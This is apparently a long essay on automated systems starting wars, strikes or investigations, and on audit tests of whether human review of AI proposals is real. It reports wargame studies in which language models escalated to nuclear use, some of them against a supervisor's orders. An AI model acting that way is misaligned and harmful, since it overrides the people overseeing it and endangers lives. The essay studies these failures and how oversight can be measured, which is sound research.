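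Even a binding agreement might leave out most of the cases above. If the experts keep their current definition, the agreement would cover the Saker Scout in autonomous mode and probably a Patriot set to fire automatically. It would not cover Lavender or Maven, because a person approves the targets and separate weapons carry out the strikes.

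## War and retaliation begun by automated systems

In the strikes described above, people had already decided to fight, and the question was who or what chose the targets. An automated system could also fire the first shot between two countries at peace. Whether a war followed would depend on how much control their armed forces had given to machines and on what the two governments did next.

### An accidental shot

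*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) quotes a hypothetical example from a *New York Times* blog. Estonian and Russian soldiers are patrolling their border in the snow. Each side has with it a tracked robot with a machine gun and sensors for identifying threats. An Estonian soldier trips, and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot records the shots and classifies them as an attack. In less than a second, both robots fire on the soldiers, leaving a dozen dead or injured.

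The Russian robot made the first move, in the sense used here, when it treated the shots as an attack and turned its gun on the people opposite. The Estonian soldier's accident came before either robot acted, but it was not a first move because he singled nobody out.

A human could have made the first move if the Russian commander had set the robot to hold its fire until a soldier gave the order. The robot would only have proposed an attack, and a soldier might have noticed that the man with the rifle was lying face down in the snow. In a real ambush, people could have died because of the delay. But the robot could have sounded an alarm or moved in front of the patrol while somebody worked out what had happened.

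In this example, the robots start a firefight, but the two governments still have to decide whether to start a war. They would be deciding after their own soldiers had died, and much of the evidence about that one second would come from the robots. Neither government would have much reason to trust the other's recording.

Deeks, an American law professor, later described a case in which every machine works as its designers intended. Armed underwater drones from one country detect another country's drones near its waters, move closer and use sonar to examine them. The second group is programmed to jam the sonar. The first group treats jamming as hostile and fires warning shots, and the second, built to defend itself against anything that shoots in its direction, sinks the first with missiles. Erskine and Miller (2026) note in *Computer says, “war”* that the conflict escalates partly because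 the machines cannot interpret the shots as a warning, as a human captain probably would have.

In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine (2025) reports that Deeks thinks such errors would probably break international law unless the state had made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake. Deeks suggests that close allies test their systems against one another, in friendly and hostile settings, to find bad interactions early. This is sensible, but the interactions that matter most are with adversaries, who are unlikely to take part in such tests.

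### Advice and automated self-defence

Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways in which AI could contribute to a decision to go to war. In *automated self-defence*, the system calculates a response and carries it out, as the robots and drones did. In *decision support*, it only advises the leaders who decide. Suppose software warns a president that a neighbouring country will probably invade within a week, and the president orders an attack to prevent it. Although the president made the decision, the software made the first move if nobody had suspected the neighbour before the warning.

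In Afghanistan, an American special forces unit and its contractors tested a program that reportedly predicted insurgent attacks with 70% accuracy. Wars between states may be much harder to predict. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) points out that machine learning finds correlations in past examples, and that there have been relatively few internationally recognised armed attacks since 1945. States also move troops to a border as a bluff. A program that had learned to associate troop movements with invasions might therefore recommend a pre-emptive attack on a country that was only bluffing.

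Advice from AI might also prevent wars. In Erskine's report, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that it could help leaders recognise when an adversary is acting out of fear, and when their own actions have caused that fear. Their argument is plausible, but it relies on theory and thought experiments about past crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis.

Erskine and Miller complain that international talks on military AI have concentrated on weapons used during a war and mostly ignored systems that might help start one. They acknowledge that their predictions are speculative. Governments have a reason to keep such systems off the agenda, since few would let outsiders regulate how they decide whether to fight.

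### Who may delegate a war

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but *Delegating War Powers* (2024) observes that every major American war of the previous sixty years relied on authority that Congress had delegated to the president. Presidents have in turn delegated some of their authority. Documents published by Burr (2001) show that in the 1950s Dwight Eisenhower gave military commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies.

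In a 2024 paper, *Delegating War Initiation to Machines*, Deeks asks whether an autonomous system would be another link in this chain. Her examples include a nuclear command system that judges for itself when an attack is imminent. In a UVA Law interview, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, she warns that even delegation to people can weaken civilian command of the armed forces and make it hard to tell who made a decision, and that the person who receives the power may not use it as the president intended.

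Some of these problems would be worse with a machine. Eisenhower wanted his commanders to understand the spirit of his instructions as well as the letter, and had his defense secretary find a way to brief them. Ordinary software can only carry out instructions as written. Deeks, Lubell and Murray write that legal tests, such as whether force is "necessary", are hard to turn into code, partly because states disagree about what the tests mean.

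As with other automatic weapons, the president hands over more of the decision when the system's task is broader. A president who allows the system only to shoot down missiles heading for Washington has made nearly all of the decision. Allowing it to attack another country whenever it calculates that an attack is "imminent" also hands over the judgment of what counts as imminent, which presidents and their lawyers have argued over for generations.

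Deeks wants Congress to pass laws that ensure strong oversight of such systems. Congress would first have to know about them, which may be difficult. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, a law review article, finds that Congress, and sometimes even the president, does not know the full range of powers that presidents have already delegated to officials.

### The tempo threshold

The usual reason for leaving such decisions to machines is speed. A crew cannot make a real decision once it has less time to respond than it needs to understand what is happening, a point that can be called the tempo threshold.

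In an invented example, a ship's radar detects a missile 60 seconds before impact, and the ship's gun needs 20 seconds to stop it. The crew have 40 seconds to make sure that it isn't an airliner. If the missile flew twice as fast, they would have 30 seconds' warning and only 10 seconds to decide, a quarter of the time they had before. Better training or a clearer display could help offset this by reducing the time the crew need to understand what the radar has detected.

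The best-known statement of the idea applies it to whole battles. In a 2017 report for an American think tank, Elsa Kania said that some Chinese military writers expected a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat is too fast for humans to follow and armies have to hand most decisions to machines. American writers use "hyperwar" for much the same idea.

Armies would cause much of the singularity themselves, although these writers tend to describe it as something that will happen to armies. The speed of an enemy's decisions, unlike a missile's flight time, is partly a result of the enemy's choice to automate them, perhaps because it expected the other side to do so. Deeks, Lubell and Murray cite a former senior Pentagon official who argued that robots that waited for human permission would lose to enemy robots that did not. If he was right, each of two rival countries may feel forced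 to automate even though both would prefer that neither did. Rivals can sometimes solve this kind of problem by agreement if each can check what the other is doing, but that is difficult with software.

The need for speed is a good reason to automate interception but usually a poor reason to automate retaliation, because a state only has to automate what must happen before an attack hits. A ship must stop an incoming missile within seconds, but if it survives, its captain can ask who fired and why before deciding whether to fire back.

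*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover defensive systems that have to react at once. An Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, four times the proposed minimum, so the rule would guarantee a pause but not necessarily enough time for a person to judge the target.

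Others would divide decisions by their importance. The American Security Project, a think tank, expects machines to take over tactical decisions while people keep the strategic ones. But a clearly tactical decision, such as opening fire on a patrol in the border example, could still bring two governments close to war.

### Nuclear warning

Automatic retaliation is easiest to justify when an attack might destroy the means of retaliating or kill everyone with the authority to order it. A nuclear attack could do either with little warning. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take much less.

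On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre when its satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Petrov could not fire anything himself. His job was to pass warnings to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to advise the country's leaders. He reported this one as a false alarm because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds.

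If Petrov had passed on the warning and the Soviet Union had retaliated, the satellite system would have made the first move in a nuclear war. But passing it on would not necessarily have led to war, because his superiors might have waited for ground radar to confirm the missiles or reasoned as he did. Petrov later admitted that he had been far from certain. The episode shows that a person can stop a machine's mistake by using knowledge the machine lacks, in this case about how a real attack would probably begin. A programmer could have built that knowledge into the software, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

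The Soviet Union was meanwhile building Perimeter, a system for retaliating after its leaders were dead. It entered service in 1985. According to the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), it worked roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the military leadership.
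4. If there had been explosions and the leadership was silent, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. Those officers could fire special rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining nuclear missiles.

Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. In the version they built, people activated the system and approved any launch, but the system determined when the officers in the bunker had to decide whether to launch. Those officers would have had little information beyond what the system provided. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

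Perimeter may also have made a nuclear war less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, so Perimeter could have given Soviet leaders more time to decide. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes giving AI the authority to launch as dangerous because it might cause an accidental launch, but potentially stabilising because it could deter an attack. Deterrence works only if the enemy knows about the system, though, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

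Hardly any government now says it wants a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over their use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some commitment of this kind by August 2026. The exceptions were Israel and North Korea. A North Korean law of 2022 calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, but this may mean that officers would follow a standing order, as Eisenhower's commanders could have done.

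These commitments mostly concern the order to launch, but Petrov's problem arose earlier, when a machine reported an attack. American guidance also requires a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision. Erskine and Miller still worry that leaders could endorse computer outputs they can neither understand nor check. If several of the 18 US intelligence organisations used their own AI systems, a president might receive conflicting warnings and have a few minutes to choose between them.

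In Erskine's report, Benjamin Zala recommends limiting what governments use AI-assisted warnings for. A state could, for example, respond to such a warning by moving its forces out of danger. This would protect them if the warning was right and do much less harm than a launch if it was wrong, although an adversary that saw the forces moving might think the state was preparing to attack.

### Automated cyber defence

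Malicious code can spread through a network before anyone reads the first alert, so some automation is unavoidable. Deeks, Lubell and Murray wrote in 2018 that, as far as they knew, most cyber defences only protected their own network, for instance by disconnecting it from others. They expected some states to add automatic counterattacks that disable the attacker's computers. Without human input, such a system would have to determine whether the intrusion was serious enough to count as an armed attack, and then choose a lawful and proportionate response. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons did not cover such systems.

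The most useful distinction is between responses people can reverse and those they can't. If software wrongly blocks a supplier's computers, an engineer can reconnect them an hour later, but nobody can undo physical damage that way. In the interview, Deeks describes a system that could cause such damage by responding to an attack with code already hidden in the attacker's networks.

Reversible responses can still do permanent harm. A patient may die if a hospital loses its computers for an hour. Briefly disabling a foreign air-defence radar may convince its owners that bombers are on the way. A cautious rule would therefore let software act alone only if its action was reversible and stayed within the defender's own network, and a person would decide on anything else.

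This rule would also help against deception. Deeks, Lubell and Murray describe an attacker that routes its attack through a third country's critical infrastructure, hoping the victim's software will strike back at the wrong state. The trick would achieve very little if the software only cut the connection, but if it counterattacked a power grid, it would be making the first move against a country that had done nothing.

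The third country might also have an automated defence. Deeks, Lubell and Murray warn that two states could then be in an armed conflict before either knew it. They suggest limits on what the software may do and an alarm that alerts people when an exchange begins to escalate.

### Crises played by language models

Since 2024, researchers have tested how large language models behave when they play national leaders in a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early study in which Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. All the models escalated at first, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still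 more common than escalation and that nuclear strikes were rare. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

The most detailed game so far had much higher rates of nuclear use. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, before seeing the other's choice. The game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Each model played six games against each rival and both sides of one game against itself, for 14 appearances in all.

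| Highest levels reached, out of 14 appearances | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or beyond | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or beyond | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from the accident rule, although it had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

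Jensen and colleagues gave eight models a simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied the country and some of the wording to produce 9,514 questions, each with a fixed set of answers. Each model answered every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. On average, models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because the two countries' real strategies differ.

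The two sets of results differ partly because Payne's figures are for whole games and Jensen's are for single answers. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in more than a quarter of games lasting 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games. That is still well below 9 in 14. The rest of the gap may come from the deadlines, an opponent who keeps escalating, or the fact that every one of Payne's games had a winner.

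None of this shows what real states would do, because a model in a game has no cities to lose and no generals or allies to argue with. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a similar study, states that it does not aim to show that models behave like states. Payne's games and Jensen's escalation questions begin with a crisis or conflict already under way, so they test how far a model will escalate more than whether it would start a war.

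Few studies compare models with people. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes. In the first round of a similar simulation in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), the human playing the United States picked the mildest economic measure, sanctions on Communist Party members. One of six models did the same, and the other five picked something stronger. One choice by one player is very little evidence, and people in a simulation, like models, face no real consequences.

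The simulations are more informative about models as advisers, since armed forces already use models for analysis. Some models recommend a nuclear strike much less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. In Jensen's study, a model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked once would probably get a persuasive explanation with the answer, and would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

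## How to tell whether the shift has happened

An auditor who looks at a single letter from the fraud unit learns very little about whether software has taken over the unit's first moves. To find out, the auditor has to compare many cases, or change something and see what happens. The seven tests below are working proposals rather than statutory tests, and any of them can mislead if used alone.

### Where the cases came from

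The most direct test is to measure the share of cases in which software first singled out the person. The unit records what singled the person out when it opens each case, and the auditor calculates the share from these records. If it is above half, software makes most of the first moves. The other six tests mostly concern how much the human contribution matters once a case has begun.

The closest published measure comes from Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, who study AI agents that run supply chains. Their "initiative rate" is the share of tasks that the system generated itself, and their "consultation rate" is the share on which it had to ask someone outside for information or approval. They combine the two:

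autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If the fraud unit's software starts 80% of the cases and an officer must approve every case, the initiative rate is 0.8 and the consultation rate is 1. With equal weights, the score is 0.4, whether the officers study every file or none. In Trumpler and colleagues' simulation, the "user" was a function that approved every request, yet each request still counted as outside control. The initiative rate alone is therefore more useful here. It still needs careful interpretation, because their tasks include small steps towards a goal that somebody else set.

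Any count of origins depends on what staff write down. An officer who opens a file because the software displayed a name, then finds an undeclared account, may honestly record the account as the origin. It would be safer for the software to log each proposal and its time automatically, so that an auditor could compare it with the first human entry in the file.

### Whether the case would have happened anyway

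The unit could hide a random 100 of the software's proposals from its staff and count how many of those claimants they investigate within six months anyway. Suppose they investigate five, compared with 98 of every 100 proposals they see. Then nearly all the investigations that follow the software's proposals would not have happened without it. If staff investigated 90 of the hidden claimants, the software would mostly be causing investigations to start earlier.

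A low figure may mean that the frauds were hard to find, or that officers stopped looking once the software did it for them. The test also lets some real fraud continue for six months. That may be tolerable in a benefits agency, but nobody should hide alerts about children in danger or incoming missiles.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an existing formula for scoring each party's responsibility in a single past case, before proposing a new model. The score is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party's action made the difference. If the letter needed both the software's flag and the officer's click, N is 0 for each, and both score 1. If a neighbour had also rung, the flag would have mattered only without the call, so the software would score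 ½. The officer would still score 1, even if they clicked without reading anything. Douer and Meyer consider the formula of limited use for designing systems because it is applied to one known set of past actions instead of averaging over the cases a system is likely to meet.

### How long reviewers take

An auditor can log how long officers spend on each proposal and compare it with the time a competent officer needs to check a file. If a proper check takes 15 minutes and the typical approval takes 40 seconds, the officers cannot be checking most of the files.

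No single minimum review time would suit every task. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes an experiment in which airport screeners had twelve seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a bag contained a prohibited article. That may be enough when the image contains everything the screener needs, but someone checking a claimant for fraud needs more than a name. How long reviewers work without a break matters too. The EU rule that CASRA quotes normally limits screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing, or 100 images at twelve seconds each, followed by a break of at least ten minutes.

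A very short review is good evidence that nobody checked the file, but a long one is much weaker evidence that somebody did, because a file can stay open while the reviewer is away. Average review times can also hide a batch of approvals that an officer made in the last minute of the day.

### How often they say no

Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are correct, and officers approve 980. Then officers approved at least 80 of the 100 wrong proposals, and more if any of the 20 they rejected were correct. The table shows other possible breakdowns of the 20 rejections, and how the numbers change if the software is more accurate.

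| Which proposals officers rejected | Errors approved if 900 proposals were correct | Errors approved if 980 were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 errors | 80 | 0 |
| 20 at random | About 98 | About 20 |
| 20 correct proposals | 100 | 20 |

The override rate is 2% in every column. With the more accurate software, a perfect reviewer would reject exactly 20 proposals, but so might an officer who simply rejected every fiftieth name. A low override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether officers are checking the proposals. An auditor can interpret it only by knowing how often the software is wrong, which requires reinvestigating a random sample of the approved cases from the beginning. In the middle column, a sample of 100 approved cases would contain at least eight errors on average.

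*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends looking at near misses, the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, and whether they could change the outcome. It calls review that looks real but has little effect "fictional human oversight".

### Planting errors

The auditor can also add mistakes on purpose and see who notices. Airports already do this with X-ray machines that insert a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the pictures of a small percentage of real bags, then show the screener whether they found it.

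The fraud unit could mix 50 false proposals in with the real ones. Each would contain a flaw that a careful reader of the file could find, such as a bank account that belongs to somebody else with the same name. If officers approved a false proposal, the auditor would withdraw it before a letter went out. If officers rejected ten of the 50, or 20%, that would fit the best case in the table, in which they caught 20 of the 100 real errors. If they rejected only one, or 2%, they would be rejecting bad proposals no more often than good ones, and their review would add nothing. The unit would need to compare the rejection rates for false and good proposals, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

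With a sample of only 50, ten catches are compatible with a true catch rate of anywhere from about 11% to 33%, so the results are better for judging a whole unit than a single officer.

This is probably the best test of human review, but it can mislead in several ways. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) point out that the airport images must be realistic, because otherwise screeners can spot the insertion instead of the weapon. An officer could likewise spot a made-up claimant who has no old letters on file. The paper also reports that the images increase screeners' attention. That helps in an airport, but officers who know about the test may do better during it than on an ordinary day. Auditors can also plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. If the national address register is wrong, the software, the officer and the auditor may all rely on it. An army could run such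 a test safely only in an exercise.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare this kind of experiment with a checklist. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop it. A checklist would record whether the officer has had training and whether there is a stop button. The officers who let 98 errors through could easily pass it. Langer and colleagues suggest that regulators might start with a checklist and run experiments where its results are unclear, because experiments are expensive and some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer. The second problem hardly arises when the error is a bank account that belongs to someone else, because whose account it is has a right answer.

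Asking reviewers how well they are doing is no substitute for testing them with planted errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested ways of helping people check the work of AI agents. With a new display, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most controlled studies in this field use artificial checking tasks, which is a good reason to plant errors in the unit's own work instead of relying on laboratory results.

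### What happens if nobody acts

The auditor can test this by leaving a few proposals unanswered. The software needs a person's agreement if the proposals lapse, but the person has only a veto if the letters go out after ten days. Michigan's computer similarly went ahead when questionnaires were not answered.

The official default may not be the one followed in practice. If a supervisor chases officers about every proposal they have not approved, approval is the default in practice. Douer and Meyer find that, if one ignores time, a human who must approve an action (in the loop) and one who can veto it (on the loop) may contribute equally to the result, because they have the same information and the same choice. But time matters, because a human with ten days to veto a proposal can examine it far more thoroughly than one with ten seconds.

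It also helps to reject a few test proposals and check that no letter follows. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a system might ignore or even invert a person's answers. They add that examples alone cannot prove what kind of influence the person has, and that proving it requires a close analysis of the program.

### Working with the system off

In the last test, the unit switches the software off for a month and checks whether officers still open sound cases from tips and their own reading of the files. If they don't know where to begin, the approval step has lost much of its value, because people who can't build a case will struggle to recognise a bad one.

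If a unit opens 500 cases a week with the software and 100 without it, the drop does not by itself show that the shift has happened, because the unit may just have fewer names to consider. A trial without the software could also miss a real shift, because staff can keep working from the software's earlier proposals for weeks, and a few experienced officers may make up for colleagues who have never worked without it. A better trial would give each officer a set of old files with the software's flags removed and compare the officer's conclusions with what later turned out to be true.

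### Douer and Meyer's measure

Suppose somebody knew which files the software had flagged but not what the officers did with them. How much doubt about the outcome would remain? Douer and Meyer turn this into a number using entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of each possible outcome z. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. Their measure of human responsibility is

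Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where Y is the machine's classification, Z is the final action, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. The result lies between 0 and 1.

If software flags 1,000 of 2,000 files and an officer opens cases on exactly those 1,000, half the files become cases, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The flags fully predict which files become cases, so H(Z|Y) and the officer's responsibility are both 0. If a second officer opens cases on half of the flagged files and half of the others, the flags don't help predict the outcome, and that officer's responsibility is 1. An officer who opened cases on 980 of the flagged files and 20 of the others would score about 0.14.

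The calculation must include files that the software did not flag. If it covers only the software's proposals, Y is always "flagged", so knowing Y removes no uncertainty. An officer who approved 98% of the proposals would then score 1, the same as someone who ignored the software completely.

Douer and Meyer also calculate how much a perfectly rational operator would contribute when an imaginary weapon classifies objects as targets or non-targets and the operator always makes the final decision. In their main example, the operator's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, and it is close to zero when the machine is three times as good. Formal authority to overrule the machine makes little difference if a rational person would hardly ever use it.

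*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that tested the idea, in which participants classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The predictions correlated strongly with the participants' behaviour and with how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were bad at the task and had a much better system to help them. They relied on the system less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was ideal.

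The formula measures how closely people's actions follow the machine's output, not whether they thought about it, so "responsibility" overstates what the score shows. The first officer would score 0 even after reading every file carefully and agreeing with the software each time, and the second would still score 1 if the decisions came from coin tosses. The formula also assumes that people and machine behave in a stable way, and it leaves out the time available. The score is most useful alongside the results from the planted errors. Among officers who score near 0, those who catch most of the planted errors are probably careful people with good software, while those who catch almost none are rubber-stamping.

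### Measuring AI agents in use

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of AI agents' autonomy rely on capability tests, which measure how well an agent performs rather than how independently it acts. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), for instance, defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex level of task at which its success rate stays above a chosen threshold. This shows how much people could leave to the agent, but not how much they actually do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to measuring independence. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability, and proposes using logs to measure how much help an agent requests from a user to finish a task.

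Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports figures from real use, many of them from the company's programming agent, Claude Code. The typical stretch of work between stops lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so users' habits and trust probably explain part of it.

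New users let Claude Code run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. An auditor who counted only approvals would wrongly conclude that they had stopped supervising. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, so the agent largely chose when to consult a human.

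Across a wider sample of its customers' agents, Anthropic found that 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and could not see whether customers reviewed the work later. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners, which found that 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Ten steps might be ten spreadsheet corrections or ten payments, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what each step did.

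Counting these contacts matters because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its finished output. But the counts mostly describe how far an agent goes once it has a task. Learning who made the first move would also require recording who assigned the task and who chose the person it affected.

### Loss of control is a different question

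Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They say a loop can fail in sensing, deciding or intervening. The fraud unit's sensing fails if its records cover mainly the kinds of people its software already flags. Its decision-making fails if officers approve nearly every error, and its intervention fails if a rejection arrives after the letter has gone out.

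Chin and colleagues add three other ways to lose control. An organisation may be unable to set or change its goals, as when a contract fixes what the software looks for. It may lack the capacity to cope, as when ten officers face ten thousand proposals. Or its parts may pursue different goals, as when the software maximises the money recovered while the agency wants correct payments. They also insist that control always belongs to somebody in particular, at a specific level. An agency's director may have firm control of the budget while the officers have no control over the cases.

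This account helps to identify which part of a system needs repair, but it doesn't show whether a human or an AI makes the first move. A smoke alarm always makes the first move, yet the people in the building keep control. A unit can also lose control while people start every case. Chin and colleagues mention courts flooded with fake evidence generated by AI, which overwhelms them even though AI runs no part of the court. Forged tips could do the same to a fraud unit. Loss of control and a shift in the first move are therefore not evidence of each other.

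### One threshold or several

If the software starts 49% of the unit's cases in January and 51% in February, it has passed the halfway mark, but nothing important has changed. Any exact line is arbitrary in this way, as the age of adulthood is, though a legislature may still need one. An auditor who checks a random sample of 1,000 files can estimate the share only to within about three percentage points, so it would be sensible to treat results within that margin of the line as undecided.

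A bigger difficulty is that the tests can give different dates. For example, the software might start more than half of a unit's cases in its first year of use. In the third year, the share of planted errors that officers catch might drop from 60% to 5%, and in the sixth, the last officer who had worked without the software might retire. At some point the follow-on rate may also reach 1, so that the loop could continue without tips. The order could easily be different. An agency that lays off its investigators on the day it installs the software loses their skills before the software has started any cases.

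The shift has several thresholds, each a little blurred, and the right one depends on why someone is asking. In this example, software makes most of the first moves from the first year, people stop making real decisions in the third, and going back becomes hard in the sixth. The shift in the narrow sense happened in the first year, but a court asking whether an officer had truly decided a claimant's case would care more about the third year.

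A single figure for the whole unit can also hide a shift in one group of its cases. If the software starts 30% of all cases but 95% of those against people who have recently moved house, the shift has already happened for those people.

### Secrecy and missing records

Every test needs records or access that outsiders often lack. Suppose a unit's files show that software started 300 of its 1,000 cases and people started 200, but don't record who or what started the other 500. The software's share could be anything from 30% to 80%, and no statistical method can narrow that range much unless there is good reason to think the unrecorded cases resemble the rest.

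Investigators sometimes deliberately hide how a case began. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration was passing tips from wiretaps, informants and a database of phone records to other agents, and telling them to reconstruct the investigation to hide the unit's role. The case file then shows a human first move, such as a traffic stop, as the start of the case, even though the tip came first. If software supplied such a tip, a count of how cases began would wrongly attribute the case to a human, and outsiders would have no reason to doubt it.

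The remaining tests fail in other ways. A claimant cannot find out how long the officer spent on her file. An outside researcher cannot plant errors or switch the system off, and an agency that runs these tests itself can choose to publish only the results it likes. Even a willing agency may have only part of the information. Anthropic could see what its customers' agents did but not what people did with the results, while a customer may know what people did with the results but not what the agents did.

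A court or legislature could partly address this by presuming that software started any case with no recorded origin, unless the agency proved otherwise. The presumption would be wrong in some cases where the agency had acted honestly, particularly old ones, but it would give agencies a reason to keep the record. It would be much harder to apply to military targeting, where the records may be complete but secret. An inspector with a security clearance could examine those logs and run the tests, but the public would have to trust the inspector's findings.

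## Arguments for and against keeping the first move human

If an audit finds that software starts most of the fraud unit's cases, the agency still has to decide whether that is bad. It could give the first move back to its officers, or keep the software and check its proposals more carefully. There are four main arguments for a human first move and four against, though several concern who can stop an action rather than who starts it.

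### Somebody must be answerable

When a machine does harm, the operator is usually responsible if it behaved as its manual describes, and the manufacturer if it didn't, as Matthias (2004) observes in *The responsibility gap*. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold fits neither rule. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner did nothing wrong. This is a *responsibility gap*, because nobody had enough control over the lift to be responsible.

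This suggests an argument for human first moves:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning machine does.
3. So when such a machine starts an action that goes wrong, nobody is responsible.
4. A state should not punish or kill people by a method that leaves nobody responsible for its mistakes.
5. Therefore a person should start these actions.

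Matthias stops at step 3 because he doubts that society can realistically give up learning machines. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) defends step 4 for war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers could not have predicted its choice, and its commander did not control the aircraft. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape an adult's control but too young to bear the blame. Using such a weapon is therefore unfair either to its victims or to the officer blamed for it.

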